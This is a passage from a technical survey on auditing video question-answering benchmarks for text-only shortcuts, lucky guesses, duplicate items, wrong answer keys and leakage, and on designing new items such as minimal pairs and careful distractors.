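Bamman and colleagues removed 151 questions, leaving 628, so that the three models scored about 25% from the title and year alone. They then checked whether knowledge of the films still raised scores. Films with more web search results were no easier for the models they tested and, if anything, were harder, with correlations between −0.25 and −0.45. Films that the models could recognise from a few frames were no easier either. Gemini 3 Flash named the film from a group of five frames 28% of the time, while GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so only 2% to 3% of the time.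 A benchmark maker therefore can't prevent recall simply by leaving out the title.

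## Auditing a whole benchmark and removing the items that fail

Each check described so far takes one thing away from a model, such as the video, the question or the order of the frames. An audit runs several checks on every item and sorts the items by which checks they fail, so that the benchmark maker can delete the failures or report them separately. Lucky guesses are a bigger problem in an audit than in a single blind test, because every extra run gives a model another chance to guess correctly. Deleting an item after any one success will therefore remove many good items, but requiring several models to succeed will keep items that only the strongest model can exploit.

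### VBenchComp: sorting items by what they need

Feng, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking Down Video LLM Benchmarks*, sort a benchmark's questions by running GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro on each one. Their procedure, VBenchComp, works as follows:

1. Both models answer without the video. If both are right, the item is language-answerable.
2. Both models answer the remaining items with the frames in order, then twice more with the frames shuffled. If both are right every time, the item is semantic, meaning that it needs the pictures but not their order.
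3. If either model is right with the frames in order and wrong after shuffling, the item is temporal.
4. Everything else goes into a group called "others", which includes items that are too hard for both models, need sound or are badly written.

They applied it to seven benchmarks. Figures are percentages of each benchmark's items:

| Benchmark | Language-answerable | Semantic | Temporal | Others |
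|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 34.8 | 37.6 | 8.7 | 18.8 |
| Video-MME | 31.1 | 30.0 | 13.7 | 25.1 |
| MLVU | 28.6 | 29.6 | 17.6 | 24.2 |
| LongVideoBench | 27.2 | 23.0 | 17.6 | 32.2 |
| EgoSchema | 26.6 | 36.4 | 9.0 | 28.0 |
| Perception Test | 19.0 | 32.8 | 16.3 | 31.9 |
| LVBench | 9.0 | 20.7 | 22.9 | 47.3 |

Requiring two models to agree removes most lucky guesses from the first step, but not all. Two models that guess at random among four options are both right on one item in 16 (6%), so luck could account for most of LVBench's 9%.

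The temporal group is less reliable because some of its items are probably just hard. If neither model can answer an item and each makes a fresh guess on every run, there is a chance of between a quarter and two fifths that at least one model will be right with the frames in order and wrong after shuffling, and the item will count as temporal. The exact figure depends on whether a model has to fail one shuffle or both. Real models repeat many of their guesses, so the true chance is lower.

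The sorting is most useful for explaining why one model beats another. On EgoSchema's 500 questions, Qwen2-VL-7B scored 65.8% and LLaVA-Video-7B scored 61.8%, a lead of 20 questions. Qwen2-VL got 17 more of the language-answerable questions right, 2 more of the semantic ones, 5 more of the others and 4 fewer of the temporal ones. Almost all of its lead came from questions that don't need the video. Feng and colleagues also conclude that Qwen2-VL is weaker at following events over time, but that conclusion rests on a difference of 4 questions out of 45.

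They then drop the language-answerable items and those classed as "others", about half of the total, and score models on the rest. The models' ranking hardly changes, and the smaller test saves a lot of compute, since running a 72-billion-parameter model on all seven benchmarks takes 492 hours on one A100 GPU. But it is easier in one respect, because it keeps the semantic items, which GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both got right three times, and drops most of the items that both got wrong. The 72-billion-parameter models score 76% to 95% on the semantic items, so a model much stronger than GPT-4o would have little room to show its advantage.

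### Video-Oasis: six tests and a vote

In *Video-Oasis* (European Conference on Computer Vision, 2026), Lim, Shim and colleagues ran six tests on 24,416 items from 14 benchmarks. Three tests withhold the pictures and give the model only the question and options, a transcript of the speech, or a series of eight captions. The other three disrupt temporal information. Two of these give the model only the middle frame or a shuffled set of frames. In the third, a CLIP model picks the frames that best fit the question, then the option that best fits those frames.

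Three models are run on each test, and an item counts as a shortcut if all three answer it correctly on at least one test. In the first version of the paper, this removed 54% of the items and left 11,332. The abstract of the current version gives 55%. Video-MME and EgoSchema each lost 76% of their items, while TVBench, which was designed to depend on frame order, lost 45%.

The share of items counted as shortcuts depends heavily on how many models must answer correctly. If one is enough, the share rises to 93%, but this figure means almost nothing because six tests with three models each make 18 attempts per item. If every attempt were a random guess among four options, at least one would be correct on 99% of items. Even if all three models must be correct on the same test, random guessing would remove about 9% of items.

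The 9% assumes that the models guess independently, and some of them clearly don't. The three CLIP models were each right on 31% to 33% of items, where chance is 25.6%. If they guessed independently, all three would be right together on about 3% of items, but this test flagged 4,309 items, or 18%. The models must mostly make the same choices, so their agreement is little more evidence than one model's guess. Of the flagged items, 1,394 failed no other test.

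Lim and colleagues checked by hand the 1,758 items that only the shuffling test had flagged, and restored 804 of them (46%) because they did need the order of events. In one restored item, the question is what a baseball umpire did after the second ball. The models had picked the right answer from shuffled frames, but a viewer needs the sequence to know it. Lim and colleagues did not do the same check on the 1,308 items that only the caption test had flagged, although a model can learn a good deal about the order of events from a series of captions in order.

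Current models' scores on the remaining items look very low. Qwen2.5-VL-7B fell from 51.2% on the full benchmark to 29.2% on those items, and the paper describes leading models as barely better than random. The low scores are partly a result of the method, because Qwen2.5-VL was one of the models whose answers were used to decide which items to delete. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not used this way, scored 46.7%, well above chance.

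An experiment with 2,945 questions gives better evidence that the remaining items test something real. For each question, people had marked the relevant part of the video. When Eagle2.5, an open video model, received only that part, its accuracy rose from 35.0% to 50.8% on the remaining items but only from 78.0% to 80.8% on the deleted ones. The model had less room to improve on the deleted items, but its gain there was also smaller as a share of that room (13% against 24%), so finding the right moment matters more for the remaining items.

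Lim and colleagues also repeated the audit after replacing only some of the models, and found that 90% of the flagged items were the same. They kept the three CLIP models, and they kept Eagle2.5 in two of the other tests.

The audits disagree widely about how much of a benchmark needs the video. The table compares the share of items that each one would keep as a test of video, including the temporally sensitive items that Ok and Lee identified by comparing the best and worst frames:

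| Benchmark | Temporal (VBenchComp) | Sensitive to frame choice (TempCore) | Left by the six tests (Video-Oasis) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EgoSchema | 9.0% | 19.2% | 24.2% |
| Video-MME | 13.7% | 25.6% | 24.1% |
| LongVideoBench | 17.6% | 19.5% | 41.9% |
| MLVU | 17.6% | 31.0% | 47.2% |

Most of the disagreement comes from items that every model gets wrong. Video-Oasis keeps them because no model solved them by a shortcut, VBenchComp files them under "others", and TempCore gives them a sensitivity of zero. Under all three, a person must watch the video to determine whether such an item is a hard test of video understanding or a broken one. A claim that half or three quarters of a benchmark is "solvable without video" therefore depends as much on the audit's rule as on the benchmark.

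### Five levels of attack

*Video-Index* (October 2026) is the broadest audit so far. It counted 605 video benchmarks from the past five years, found public data for 342, and audited 115 that use English multiple-choice questions and don't need sound, sampling up to 300 questions from each. For each benchmark, it measured how little information an attacker needs to score almost as well as a model that watches the video, rather than labelling individual items.

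The attackers work at five levels, and each level adds to what the one before it allowed. Exploitability measures how well they do:

exploitability = accuracy of the best attacker so far − chance accuracy

Gemini 3.5 Flash, with 32 frames per video, supplies the reference accuracy. A benchmark breaks at the first level where

exploitability ≥ reference accuracy − chance accuracy − 5 points

Chance accuracy appears on both sides of the rule and cancels out, so an attacker breaks the benchmark if it scores within five points of the reference. Five points is roughly the 95% sampling margin for 300 questions. If the reference scores 60%, an attacker that reaches 55% breaks the benchmark.

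| Level | What the attackers receive | Benchmarks that break here |
|---|---|---|
| Options | the answer options | 17 |
| Text | the question as well | 13 |
| Pool | questions and answers from other items | 5 |
| Frame | one frame, or captions of 32 frames | 27 |
| Order | 32 shuffled frames, or one continuous tenth of the video | 15 |
| None | | 38 |

Attackers thus broke 35 benchmarks without seeing a frame. ExAct, a benchmark of expert comments on people's physical skills, broke at the options level. Claude Opus 5 picked the right comment on 240 of 300 items without seeing the question. In one item, only the right option says "participant" where the others say "player", and only it gives no reason for its advice. TimeScope broke at the pool level because some questions recur. Two items use videos of 180 and 3,600 seconds but ask the same question about a girl and a cup of coffee, with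 the same options and answer, so an attacker can copy the answer from one to the other.

The level at which a benchmark breaks depends on what it is meant to test. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks tend to break on text or captions, which already contain the facts. Perception benchmarks break most often at the frame level. Of the 18 temporal benchmarks, 6 broke on the options alone and 10 did not break at any level.

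That last split shows a weakness of the rule. If the reference model scores 31% on a test where chance is 25%, an attacker needs only 26% to break it. The paper notes that breaks at the options level are concentrated where the reference model scores close to chance, so some of these benchmarks may be too hard for Gemini 3.5 Flash rather than especially leaky. With chance still at 25%, a benchmark with a reference score of 90% survives an attacker that scores 84%, even though the attacker gets 59 of the reference model's 65 points above chance. Readers therefore need to see a benchmark's exploitability as well as its verdict.

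The attackers and the reference are also different models. At the frame level, Claude Opus 5 answers from captions of the 32 frames, and on 9 benchmarks it scored higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash did with the frames themselves. This may mean that the captions contain everything needed to answer the questions, or that Claude reasons better than Gemini about the same information. On 8 of the 78 benchmarks with all the frame-level tests, Gemini came within five points of the reference using one frame. These cases are easier to interpret because Gemini read the frame itself.

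At the order level, the same model kept a median of 96% of its full-video accuracy after shuffling and 78% when given a tenth of the video. These percentages aren't corrected for chance, so they overstate how much of its above-chance accuracy the model kept.

### Why newer benchmarks break earlier

Of the 26 benchmarks released up to 2024, 5 (19%) broke before any visual input, compared with 30 of the 89 (34%) released in 2025 and 2026. The rise comes entirely from the text and pool levels, where 17 of the 18 breaks are in newer benchmarks. At the options level, about 15% of benchmarks broke in each period.

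The makers' explanation is that language models now write or polish many of the items. The text-level breaks fit this explanation, but newer benchmarks don't break more often at the options level, as machine-written options should have made them do.

The trend is also uncertain. With only 26 older benchmarks, a gap between 19% and 34% could arise by chance about one time in six. The makers found that the rise persists when they count only the attacks that match each benchmark's claim, so it isn't a result of testing newer, more specialized benchmarks against irrelevant standards. But comparing human-written and machine-written items from the same videos would test the explanation far more directly than comparing benchmarks by release date.

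### Duplicate questions and shared videos

A benchmark with 2,000 questions may contain far fewer distinct ones. The *Video-Index* audit compared questions by their embeddings and found that near-duplicates make up at least half of the items in 63 of the 115 benchmarks. It then calculated the effective size of a sample of 200 items with the Vendi score, a measure of diversity. For each pair of items, it multiplied the similarity of their videos by the similarity of their questions, which gives a 200 × 200 table. It then divided the table's eigenvalues by 200 and took the exponential of their entropy. The score is 200 if no two items have anything in common and 1 if all are identical.

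The median was 32, and 39 benchmarks had 20 or fewer. The measure lowers the count sharply even when items are only mildly alike. Unrelated items seldom have a similarity of exactly zero, and 200 items with a similarity of 0.3 for every pair would count as only about 74.

Near-duplicate wording also does not mean that two items are duplicates. When the auditors looked for questions with the same video, options and answer, they removed only 368 of 34,274 sampled items, about 1%. Most near-duplicates must therefore ask the same kind of question about different footage, as in a traffic benchmark that always asks for the cause of the accident. Each of these items can be a fair test, but together they make it easier for a model to learn patterns specific to the benchmark, and they give extra weight to whatever the repeated question measures. When the auditors counted each group of near-duplicates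 as a single question, accuracy changed by more than a point on 93 benchmarks.

Benchmarks also share material. About a tenth of the items use a video that appears in another benchmark. PAI-Bench-U and PhysicalAI, two benchmarks for AI in physical settings, share 191 questions and give nearly identical scores, so reporting both adds almost no evidence beyond reporting one. Because videos are shared, one leak can contaminate several benchmarks. A search of the training data should therefore cover the footage from all of them.

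### From half a million items to 840

*Video-Index* then used the audit to build a new test from the 62,142 items that passed it, but the paper gives inconsistent counts of the items it screened. The census collected 721,324 question–answer pairs, and the 115 audited benchmarks hold 528,172 items. The abstract gives 505,518 screened items from 112 benchmarks, while the account of the screening gives 381,614 multiple-choice items from the same 112. One caption attributes the 505,518 to all 115 benchmarks. Most likely, 505,518 counts every item in the 112 benchmarks and 381,614 counts only those with answer options.

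The screening was crude. It removed every item that Qwen3-VL-8B answered from the text, the options or one frame, and every item that the much smaller Qwen3-VL-2B answered from 32 frames, in order or shuffled. An item that the small model answers from frames in order may be a good but easy test, so this step selects for difficulty as well as resistance to shortcuts.

The attacks removed 76% of the distinct questions, but that figure can't be read as the share of questions with shortcuts, because lucky guesses also remove questions. A model that guessed at random among four options, independently in each of the five conditions, would remove the same share (1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%). The match is partly coincidence, because a model tends to repeat its guesses and many items have more than four options.

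From the survivors, the makers took the 3,000 on which the attackers did worst and had Claude Opus 5 check the recorded answers against the frames. They kept 840, with at most one per video and 210 in each of four groups: perception, temporal, spatial and physical, and reasoning and knowledge. Some of the results, in percent:

| Who answered | With the video | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 9.5 | 1.4 |
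| Molmo2-8B, the best open model | 19.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5, fixed set of frames | 56.8 | 21.3 |
| Claude Opus 5, with tools | 70.6 | 24.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, with tools | 71.5 | 20.7 |
| GPT-6 Astra, with tools | 79.3 | 18.7 |
| Human volunteers | 55.0 | 17.5 |

The tools let a model jump to a moment, crop a frame or zoom in. The scores leave room for improvement, and every model scores higher when it watches the video, GPT-6 Astra by 61 points. The leading models' blind scores are low for a multiple-choice test, and would be at or below chance if each item had four options.

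The open models score far below chance without the video, and most score below chance with it. A model that simply didn't know the answers would score about chance. These models do worse because the makers kept items on which Qwen3-VL-8B's preferred answers are wrong, and similar models prefer many of the same wrong answers. The 37-point gap between Claude Opus 5 and the best open model therefore overstates the difference in skill by an unknown amount. Claude Opus 5 may also have benefited from checking the answers, since items whose answers it disputed are less likely to be in the set. Any such advantage wasn't enough to put it ahead of GPT-6 Astra.

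The rows in the table are not all based on the same questions. The tools add 13.8 points to Claude Opus 5's score in the table, but 19.8 points when the makers compare matched items. The volunteers' scores in the four groups are 56%, 68%, 56% and 40%, all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 questions per group. If so, there were about 100 questions in total, and the human average would have a margin of error of about 10 points either way.

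The makers also provide a program that draws a new test set on request. It selects items from the pool, reruns the attacks on them and replaces any that an attacker solves. In a comparison of equal-sized sets, the strongest attacker scored 13% on a set that had gone through this screening and 19% on one that hadn't. The program saves the random seed, the query and the list of items in a file so that another tester can rebuild the same test.

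### Lucky guesses and answer permutation

To avoid removing some items just because a model guessed correctly, a benchmark maker can ask the same question several times with the options in a different order. *Audio-centric Video Understanding Benchmark without Text Shortcut* (Yang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) uses a filter based on such permutations for AVUT, a benchmark about the sounds and speech in videos. For example, a model must identify which person on the screen says a certain sentence, or count how many times a rumbling sound occurs.

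The earlier version of the benchmark, described in *ACVUBench* (2025), shows why it needed an audit. It had 2,662 YouTube videos and 13,774 questions. People wrote 2,100 of the questions, and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the rest for people to review. Annotators were told to avoid questions that could be answered from text alone. Yet GPT-4o, tested without sound, correctly answered 60% of the human-written questions about what people say in the video, compared with 25% for random guessing. Gemini 1.5 Pro, which also hears the sound, got 90%. GPT-4o may have answered some questions by reading on-screen captions, but many answers could probably be guessed from the questions and options.

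In a permutation filter, a model answers several times from the question and options alone, with the options in a different order each time. The item is removed only if the model keeps choosing the correct answer. Like circular evaluation, this guards against position bias and random guessing.

The filter doesn't account for a model with a stable but baseless preference. Suppose the model always chooses the option that sounds most natural, and that this is unrelated to which option is correct. It will choose the same option in every order, and with four options it will be right on about a quarter of the items. The filter would delete all of these, even though their text contains no clue to the answer.

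An auditor can estimate how many deletions are of this kind by also counting the items on which the model is consistently wrong. If the text held no clues, the model would be consistently wrong three times as often as it was consistently right. If it is consistently right on 300 of 1,000 items and consistently wrong on another 300, baseless preference would explain about 100 of the right answers, and real clues the other 200. The auditor wouldn't know which 200 items contain clues, so they couldn't restore the rest without inspecting them, but the estimate gives a fairer figure for the benchmark as a whole.

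Some noise remains even when the video is present. In the *Video-Index* audit, shifting the sampled frames by half an interval changed the answer on 108 of the 1,103 items that the reference model had got wrong. An item's label can depend on chance details such as which frames were sampled, which is a reason to record how often each item failed, not just whether it did.

### Filtering with one model and testing another

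Filtering can also bias a benchmark against the model used as the filter. Suppose 100 four-choice items need the video and two equally weak models can't use it. Each would get about 25 right by guessing. If the auditor deletes the 25 that model A gets right without the video, and A repeats its guesses when it has the video, A scores zero on the remaining 75. Model B still gets about 19 right, so the test ranks it clearly ahead of A even though it is no better.

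In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) removed predictable items from text benchmarks using 18 different models. Filtering with a stronger model made the test harder for the other models. On two datasets that people had written to defeat a particular model, that model's accuracy fell more than the others' did.

The video audits give mixed evidence on whether filtering a benchmark with a model lowers that model's score. Qwen3-VL-8B filtered the pool for the 840-item set and has the lowest blind score on it, 1.4%, and nearly the lowest score with the video. The makers left it out when checking whether the new set ranks models in the same order as other tests. Video-Oasis shows no visible penalty. Eagle2.5, Qwen3-VL and VideoAuto-R1 all voted on which items to delete and scored 34% to 37% on the remaining items,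 while InternVL-3.5, which didn't vote, scored 34%. A vote among several families of models seems to spread the disadvantage, though Lim and colleagues didn't test for that.

A filter catches only the items that its models can exploit. *Video-Index* describes its exploitability figures as lower bounds, since a stronger attacker can only raise them. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro both answered only 9% of 1,549 LVBench questions from the text. On the same questions, Piercy and colleagues found that Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 40.4% without the video, which corresponds to about 21% known answers after correcting for guessing. On NExT-QA the order is reversed, with 35% for the older pair and about 25% for the newer model. Newer models can miss items that older ones exploit, so an auditor should combine several model families as well as use the strongest models. However,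 a stronger filter also widens the unfairness that Phang and colleagues describe.

Filtering also changes what a benchmark measures. About half of the items left by Video-Oasis concern tracking objects and the order of events, so a model's average over them reflects those abilities more than an average over the original 14 benchmarks did. The same thing happened when Brown and colleagues pruned VSI-Bench. Auditors should therefore publish the filtered items as a separate test and keep reporting the original score alongside it.

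### Wrong answer keys survive

No filter described here is designed to remove items whose recorded answer is wrong, and most make the problem worse. When the key is wrong, a model that gives the correct answer is marked as incorrect, and an attacker can match the key only by luck or by making the same mistake as the annotator. The item therefore appears to resist every shortcut and stays in the benchmark.

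Piercy and colleagues had people relabel LVBench, a widely used set of questions about long videos. They corrected 20.5% of the answer keys (about 318 of 1,549) and reworded a question, answer or distractor in more than 30% of the items. If all the corrected keys had been wrong, a model that always gave the true answer would score about 79.5% on the original benchmark, and it could be impossible to tell two excellent models apart.

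Filtering out items that can be solved by shortcuts can raise the share of wrong keys in such a benchmark, as a rough calculation shows. Lim and colleagues screened 1,345 LVBench items and kept 760. If about a fifth of the 1,345 had wrong keys, that would be about 276 items. If the shortcut tests removed a fifth of those by luck, about 220 would remain, or 29% of the filtered set. The real share is probably lower, because people also removed some badly annotated items, and because some of Piercy and colleagues' corrections may reflect rewritten items rather than wrong keys. Still, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 24.3% on the 760 items, which is close to chance, and wrong keys could be part of the reason.

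Lim and colleagues looked for bad annotations by sending items to human reviewers if five models gave five different answers, or if a model could answer from any eighth of the video. This finds ambiguous questions, but it would miss a clear question with a wrong answer key, because good models would agree with each other and disagree with the key. To catch these errors, reviewers could watch the video for every item on which several strong models give the same answer and it differs from the key.

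Models don't always agree on an answer. One item in the 840-item set uses about five minutes of footage that a shopper filmed while walking around a furniture store. The question is how many price tags the shopper has touched since shutting a drawer, and the answer in the key is four. Three leading models with tools answered "one", Claude Opus 5 with a fixed set of frames answered "three", and none of the nine open models matched the key. The question may be very hard or the key may be miscounted, and only someone who watches the footage can tell.

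Corrected keys can also help detect contamination, because a model that has memorized a benchmark's published answers will reproduce its mistakes. On the roughly 318 LVBench questions with corrected keys, a tester can count how often a model picks the old answer. If it picks the old answer much more often than the other wrong options, and a model trained before LVBench came out does not, the published key was probably in the first model's training data.

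## Writing new test items that resist shortcuts and leakage

Filtering an old benchmark can only remove items, and it can't make leaked footage unseen. Writers of new items control the footage, the questions and the answer options, and need to get all three right.

### Choosing the footage

| Footage | Protection against leakage | Cost or remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recent online video | Models that finished training before the upload can't have seen it | Newer models may train on it |
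| Newly filmed video | No model has seen it before release | Filming, consent and privacy work, and exposure after release |
| Synthetic video | The maker can generate new clips and control what differs between them | Clips may look unlike real video |
| Privately held video | It stays out of training data as long as nobody shares it | Outsiders can't check the items or the answer key |

Recent online video is the cheapest option. If a benchmark lists each video's upload date, testers can separately score the items that are newer than a model's training data. But upload dates can mislead because people re-upload old footage.

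For *SuperMemory-VQA*, Alam, Siam and colleagues (2026) recorded 52.9 hours of new footage of everyday activities with ten participants wearing camera glasses. The participants cooked, cleaned and played games in guided sessions of 30 to 45 minutes. Before release, the researchers blurred faces and number plates, cut direct interactions with people outside the study and removed sensitive details from the transcripts by hand. They also withheld the raw audio, so others can't use the recordings to test models on audio.

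Questions about newly filmed footage can still contain clues to their answers. Language models drafted the 4,853 items from captions of the recordings, and people reviewed them. Alam and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, a small language model, only the text of 1,017 questions from one participant's recordings. It scored 23.8%, where chance is 25%, and they conclude that very little information leaks through the text. A stronger model might find clues that this one missed. One of the four options is always "unanswerable", and a model may choose it simply because it can't see the video. Its score would then partly reflect how often "unanswerable" is correct.

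Synthetic footage gives test makers the most control, and a simulator can show an impossible event without filming tricks. *How Do Video Foundation Models Encode Intuitive Physics?* (2026) describes IntPhys 2 as a set of scenes with four clips each, two physically possible and two impossible. The scenes test principles such as permanence, meaning that an object continues to exist when it is out of sight. However, a model may fail because the rendering looks unfamiliar, so a low score is weaker evidence of poor understanding than it would be on real video.

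Many benchmarks mix sources. In *TOMATO*, 805 of the 1,417 videos are self-recorded or generated.

### Minimal pairs in TimeBlind

A minimal pair, like the balanced pairs in VQA v2, is two nearly identical videos or questions with different correct answers. *TimeBlind* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 600 test instances built this way. Each has two videos that show the same things but differ in how events unfold, and two questions whose answers swap between the videos. For example, a girl walking in a park might speed up in one video and slow down in the other. The model answers both questions about both videos, for four trials per instance.

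Suppose a model can't see the videos and assumes that people usually speed up:

| Video | Question | Correct answer | Blind model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girl speeds up | Does she gradually speed up? | yes | yes |
| Girl speeds up | Does she gradually slow down? | no | no |
| Girl slows down | Does she gradually speed up? | no | yes |
| Girl slows down | Does she gradually slow down? | yes | no |

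The model gets exactly half the trials right, and changing its assumption would only switch which half. Li and colleagues give credit for an instance only if all four answers are correct, so a blind model that always answers the same way scores zero. A model that flips a coin each time gets all four right with probability (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%.

They report ordinary accuracy and three stricter scores. The table compares GPT-5's results, in percent, with two imaginary guessers:

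| | Single trials | Same question, both videos | Both questions, same video | All four trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | 25 | 6.25 |
| Blind model with fixed, consistent answers | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-5, question only | 47.3 | 9.4 | 26.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5, one random frame | 52.2 | 14.8 | 32.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-5, shuffled frames | 49.6 | 10.7 | 23.2 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5, full video | 77.3 | 58.5 | 67.2 | 46.3 |

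Given only text, a single frame or unordered frames, GPT-5 scores below the coin-flip rate on the strictest measure, so these inputs barely help it. The third column also shows why requiring correct answers to both questions about one video is not enough, since a blind model can score 50% on that measure just by not contradicting itself.

The question-only run also shows how often GPT-5 gave the same answer twice. If it ignores the video, then when it gives two different answers to the same question, they are the right way round half the time. A score of 9.4% therefore implies that it gave different answers on about 19% of questions and the same answer on the other 81%.

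Given the full video, GPT-5 got 77.3% of single trials right and 46.3% of complete instances, which require all four trials to be right. Correcting for guessing lowers these scores to 55%, or (77.3 − 50) / (100 − 50), and 43%, or (46.3 − 6.25) / (100 − 6.25). The instance score is lower because GPT-5 often got only some of the four trials right, without fully telling the videos apart. People got 98.2% of the instances right.

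Some of the gap between people and models comes from frame sampling. The main tests used one frame per second, which can miss a quick movement. At five frames per second, Gemini 3 Pro's score rose from 48.2% to 56.2% and GPT-5's from 46.3% to 51.0%. Both scores fell at ten frames per second.

GPT-5 drafted descriptions and questions for the pairs, and Li and colleagues then found or made matching videos. People recorded 57.7% of the videos, and the rest came from simulation (18.3%) and the internet (24.0%). Two reviewers checked every instance and had to agree that the videos looked alike and differed only in the intended way, and that the questions had clear, correct answers. The review took 62.2 hours, or about six minutes per instance, not counting filming.

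Testers should ask each question in a separate conversation, as with TemporalBench's paired captions. If a model has learned the design and sees all four questions together, it can infer the other three answers from one correct answer, which would raise the chance score from 6.25% to 50%.

Minimal pairs suit short clips best. TimeBlind's clips average 8.5 seconds, and few people could film an hour-long lecture twice with only one detail changed. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that some differences are matters of judgment. Reviewers can reasonably disagree about whether a push was gentle or forceful.

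### Vinoground and Minimal Video Pairs

*Vinoground* (Zhang, Cai and Lee, 2024) had earlier built pairs from natural videos. GPT-4 wrote pairs of captions describing the same events in opposite orders, and the researchers searched VATEX, a captioned video dataset, for matching clips, then YouTube if they found none. In one pair, one clip shows a toddler playing on the grass before drinking from a water bottle, and the other shows the toddler drinking before playing. Both clips come from the same YouTube video, one covering seconds 5 to 15 and the other seconds 10 to 20.

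The text score requires a model to pick the right caption for each of the two videos, and the video score requires it to pick the right video for each of the two captions. Chance is 25% on both. The group score requires all four answers to be right, and the project's leaderboard lists chance as 16.7%.

That figure is correct only for models that rate how well a caption fits a video, such as CLIP. Such a model produces four ratings, one for each combination of caption and video, and passes if the two correct combinations get the two highest. There are six ways to choose the top two of four, so random ratings pass one time in six. Most video models answer four separate questions, and a model that guesses on each passes one time in 16. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's group score of 19.2% therefore looks like chance on the leaderboard but is about three times the score expected from guessing on each question.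 The best listed model, OpenAI's o3 from 2025, scored 56.6%, compared with 90.0% for people.

*A Shortcut-aware Video-QA Benchmark for Physical Understanding via Minimal Video Pairs* (Krojer, Komeili and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea on a much larger scale, with about 55,000 examples. Each video has a similar-looking partner with the same question and the opposite answer, and a model must get both right to get credit. Chance is 25%, and a model that relies only on superficial cues scores lower. People scored 92.9%, and the best open model at release scored 40.2%, which is about 20% after the correction for guessing, (40.2 − 25) / 75.

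Pairing prevents some shortcuts but doesn't make the footage new. Krojer and colleagues took their examples from nine existing sources, including first-person videos and robot recordings, and *Vinoground* relies on VATEX and YouTube. A model that has memorized the questions and answers for both videos in a pair would answer correctly without understanding either video.

The survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) states that minimal pairs block solutions based on appearance alone, but this holds only if the two videos look alike in every respect that matters. If a test maker films all the "fast" versions in the morning and all the "slow" ones in the evening, a model trained on some of the pairs could learn to judge speed from the light. The test maker can prevent this by filming both versions in one session and varying which comes first.

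### Writing the answer options

Many items are hard to write as pairs, so they depend more on their answer options to prevent shortcuts. A model should have to watch the video closely to rule out a distractor.

*Video-MME-v2* requires each question to have at least one "adversarial distractor", a wrong option that fits part of what a viewer sees or hears but contradicts the correct answer on a specific detail. Suppose a cook adds garlic, then onions and finally salt, and the question is what went in last. "Onions" is a good distractor because a model that saw only the middle of the video might choose it. "Chocolate" is a poor one because it never appears in the video. Adversarial distractors counter the easy-option problem, in which only the right answer describes something in the footage.

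Distractors can also give away the answer. If every distractor changes one detail of the right answer, the right answer becomes the option most like the others, as Cai and colleagues found in TemporalBench. A writer can avoid this by making each value of a detail appear in the same number of options. Suppose a question has three details with two possible values each: the cook cuts two or three times, holds the knife in the left or right hand, and pushes the slices left or right. If all eight combinations are used as options, each value appears in exactly four, so every option is equally similar to the rest. The method works only if all eight combinations are equally plausible, and a model that correctly identifies two of the three details still has a 50% chance of guessing right.

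Correct answers can also stand out by their length, because writers tend to qualify them more carefully. Video-MME-v2 kept the average number of words nearly the same across its eight option letters. But if the correct answers are spread evenly over the letters, those averages will be similar even when the correct answer is always the longest. A more useful check compares the length of the correct option with that of the distractors in the same item.

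Adding options lowers the chance score, from 25% with four to 12.5% with eight, but only if all of them are plausible. A model that can rule out *r* of *k* options from the text and guesses among the rest is right 1/(*k* − *r*) of the time. If four of the eight options are absurd, it scores 25%, the same as guessing among four.

An "unanswerable" option, as in *SuperMemory-VQA*, tests whether a model can recognise that the video lacks the evidence. The score then also depends on how readily the model chooses that option. In one setup, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrongly chose "unanswerable" on 70.9% of answerable questions, so its low score partly reflects caution. The share of unanswerable items also matters, because if a quarter of the items are unanswerable, a model that always chooses that option scores 25%.

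### How the Video-MME-v2 team built its benchmark

Video-MME-v2, released in April 2026, combines many of these measures. It has four questions for each of its 800 videos, 3,200 in total. Twelve annotators and 50 reviewers spent about 3,300 hours on it, or roughly an hour per question.

1. The team collected recent videos from the internet. More than 80% date from 2025 or later, and nearly 40% from after October 2025. They last 10.4 minutes on average, and 99% are under 20 minutes.
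2. It used view counts as a rough sign of quality, and left out famous works that models might remember.
3. Annotators wrote four related questions for each video, most with eight options. Some sets test one skill in several ways, and others follow a chain of reasoning step by step, which allows the team to score each set as a group.
4. Language models suggested distractors, and annotators refined them.
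5. Throughout the writing, the team tested draft questions on leading models, including Gemini 3 Pro, to find weak distractors and unclear wording. It also ran Gemini 3 Pro on the text alone and removed questions that the model could solve without the video.
6. Every question went through three rounds of review by other annotators. Reviewers who had not written the questions then checked them, with at least two people on each video. If anyone changed a question, it went through the text-only test and the independent review again.

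The last step is easy to neglect. A reviewer who clarifies a question may add a detail that reveals the answer, and a test run before the edit would not catch it.

### How well its protections worked

Later tests found that the text still contains clues. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 26.7% without the videos, where chance is 12.8%. If it either knew an answer or guessed evenly among the options, it knew about 16% of the answers, or roughly 510 questions. A model could also get this score by narrowing each question to between three and four options and guessing. The filter had removed the questions that Gemini 3 Pro could solve from text, but a later model from the same developer could solve others.

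Even without a model, the best of Piercy and colleagues' five simple text rules scored 19.9%, which is better than chance. The adversarial distractors may be one cause, if they make the right answer the most typical option. The longer questions may be another, because later questions in each set give more context, and a question that describes much of the plot gives a blind model more information to answer from. Neither explanation has been tested directly, but a benchmark maker could check both before release by comparing blind scores for each question position and running the five rules.

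Many questions can also be answered from a written summary of the video, which suggests that they don't depend on fine visual detail. In the *Video-Index* audit, accuracy on Video-MME-v2 was 48.0% with 32 frames and 39.0% with only a caption. After subtracting chance, the caption-only score was about 75% of the 32-frame score, compared with 83% on the original Video-MME.

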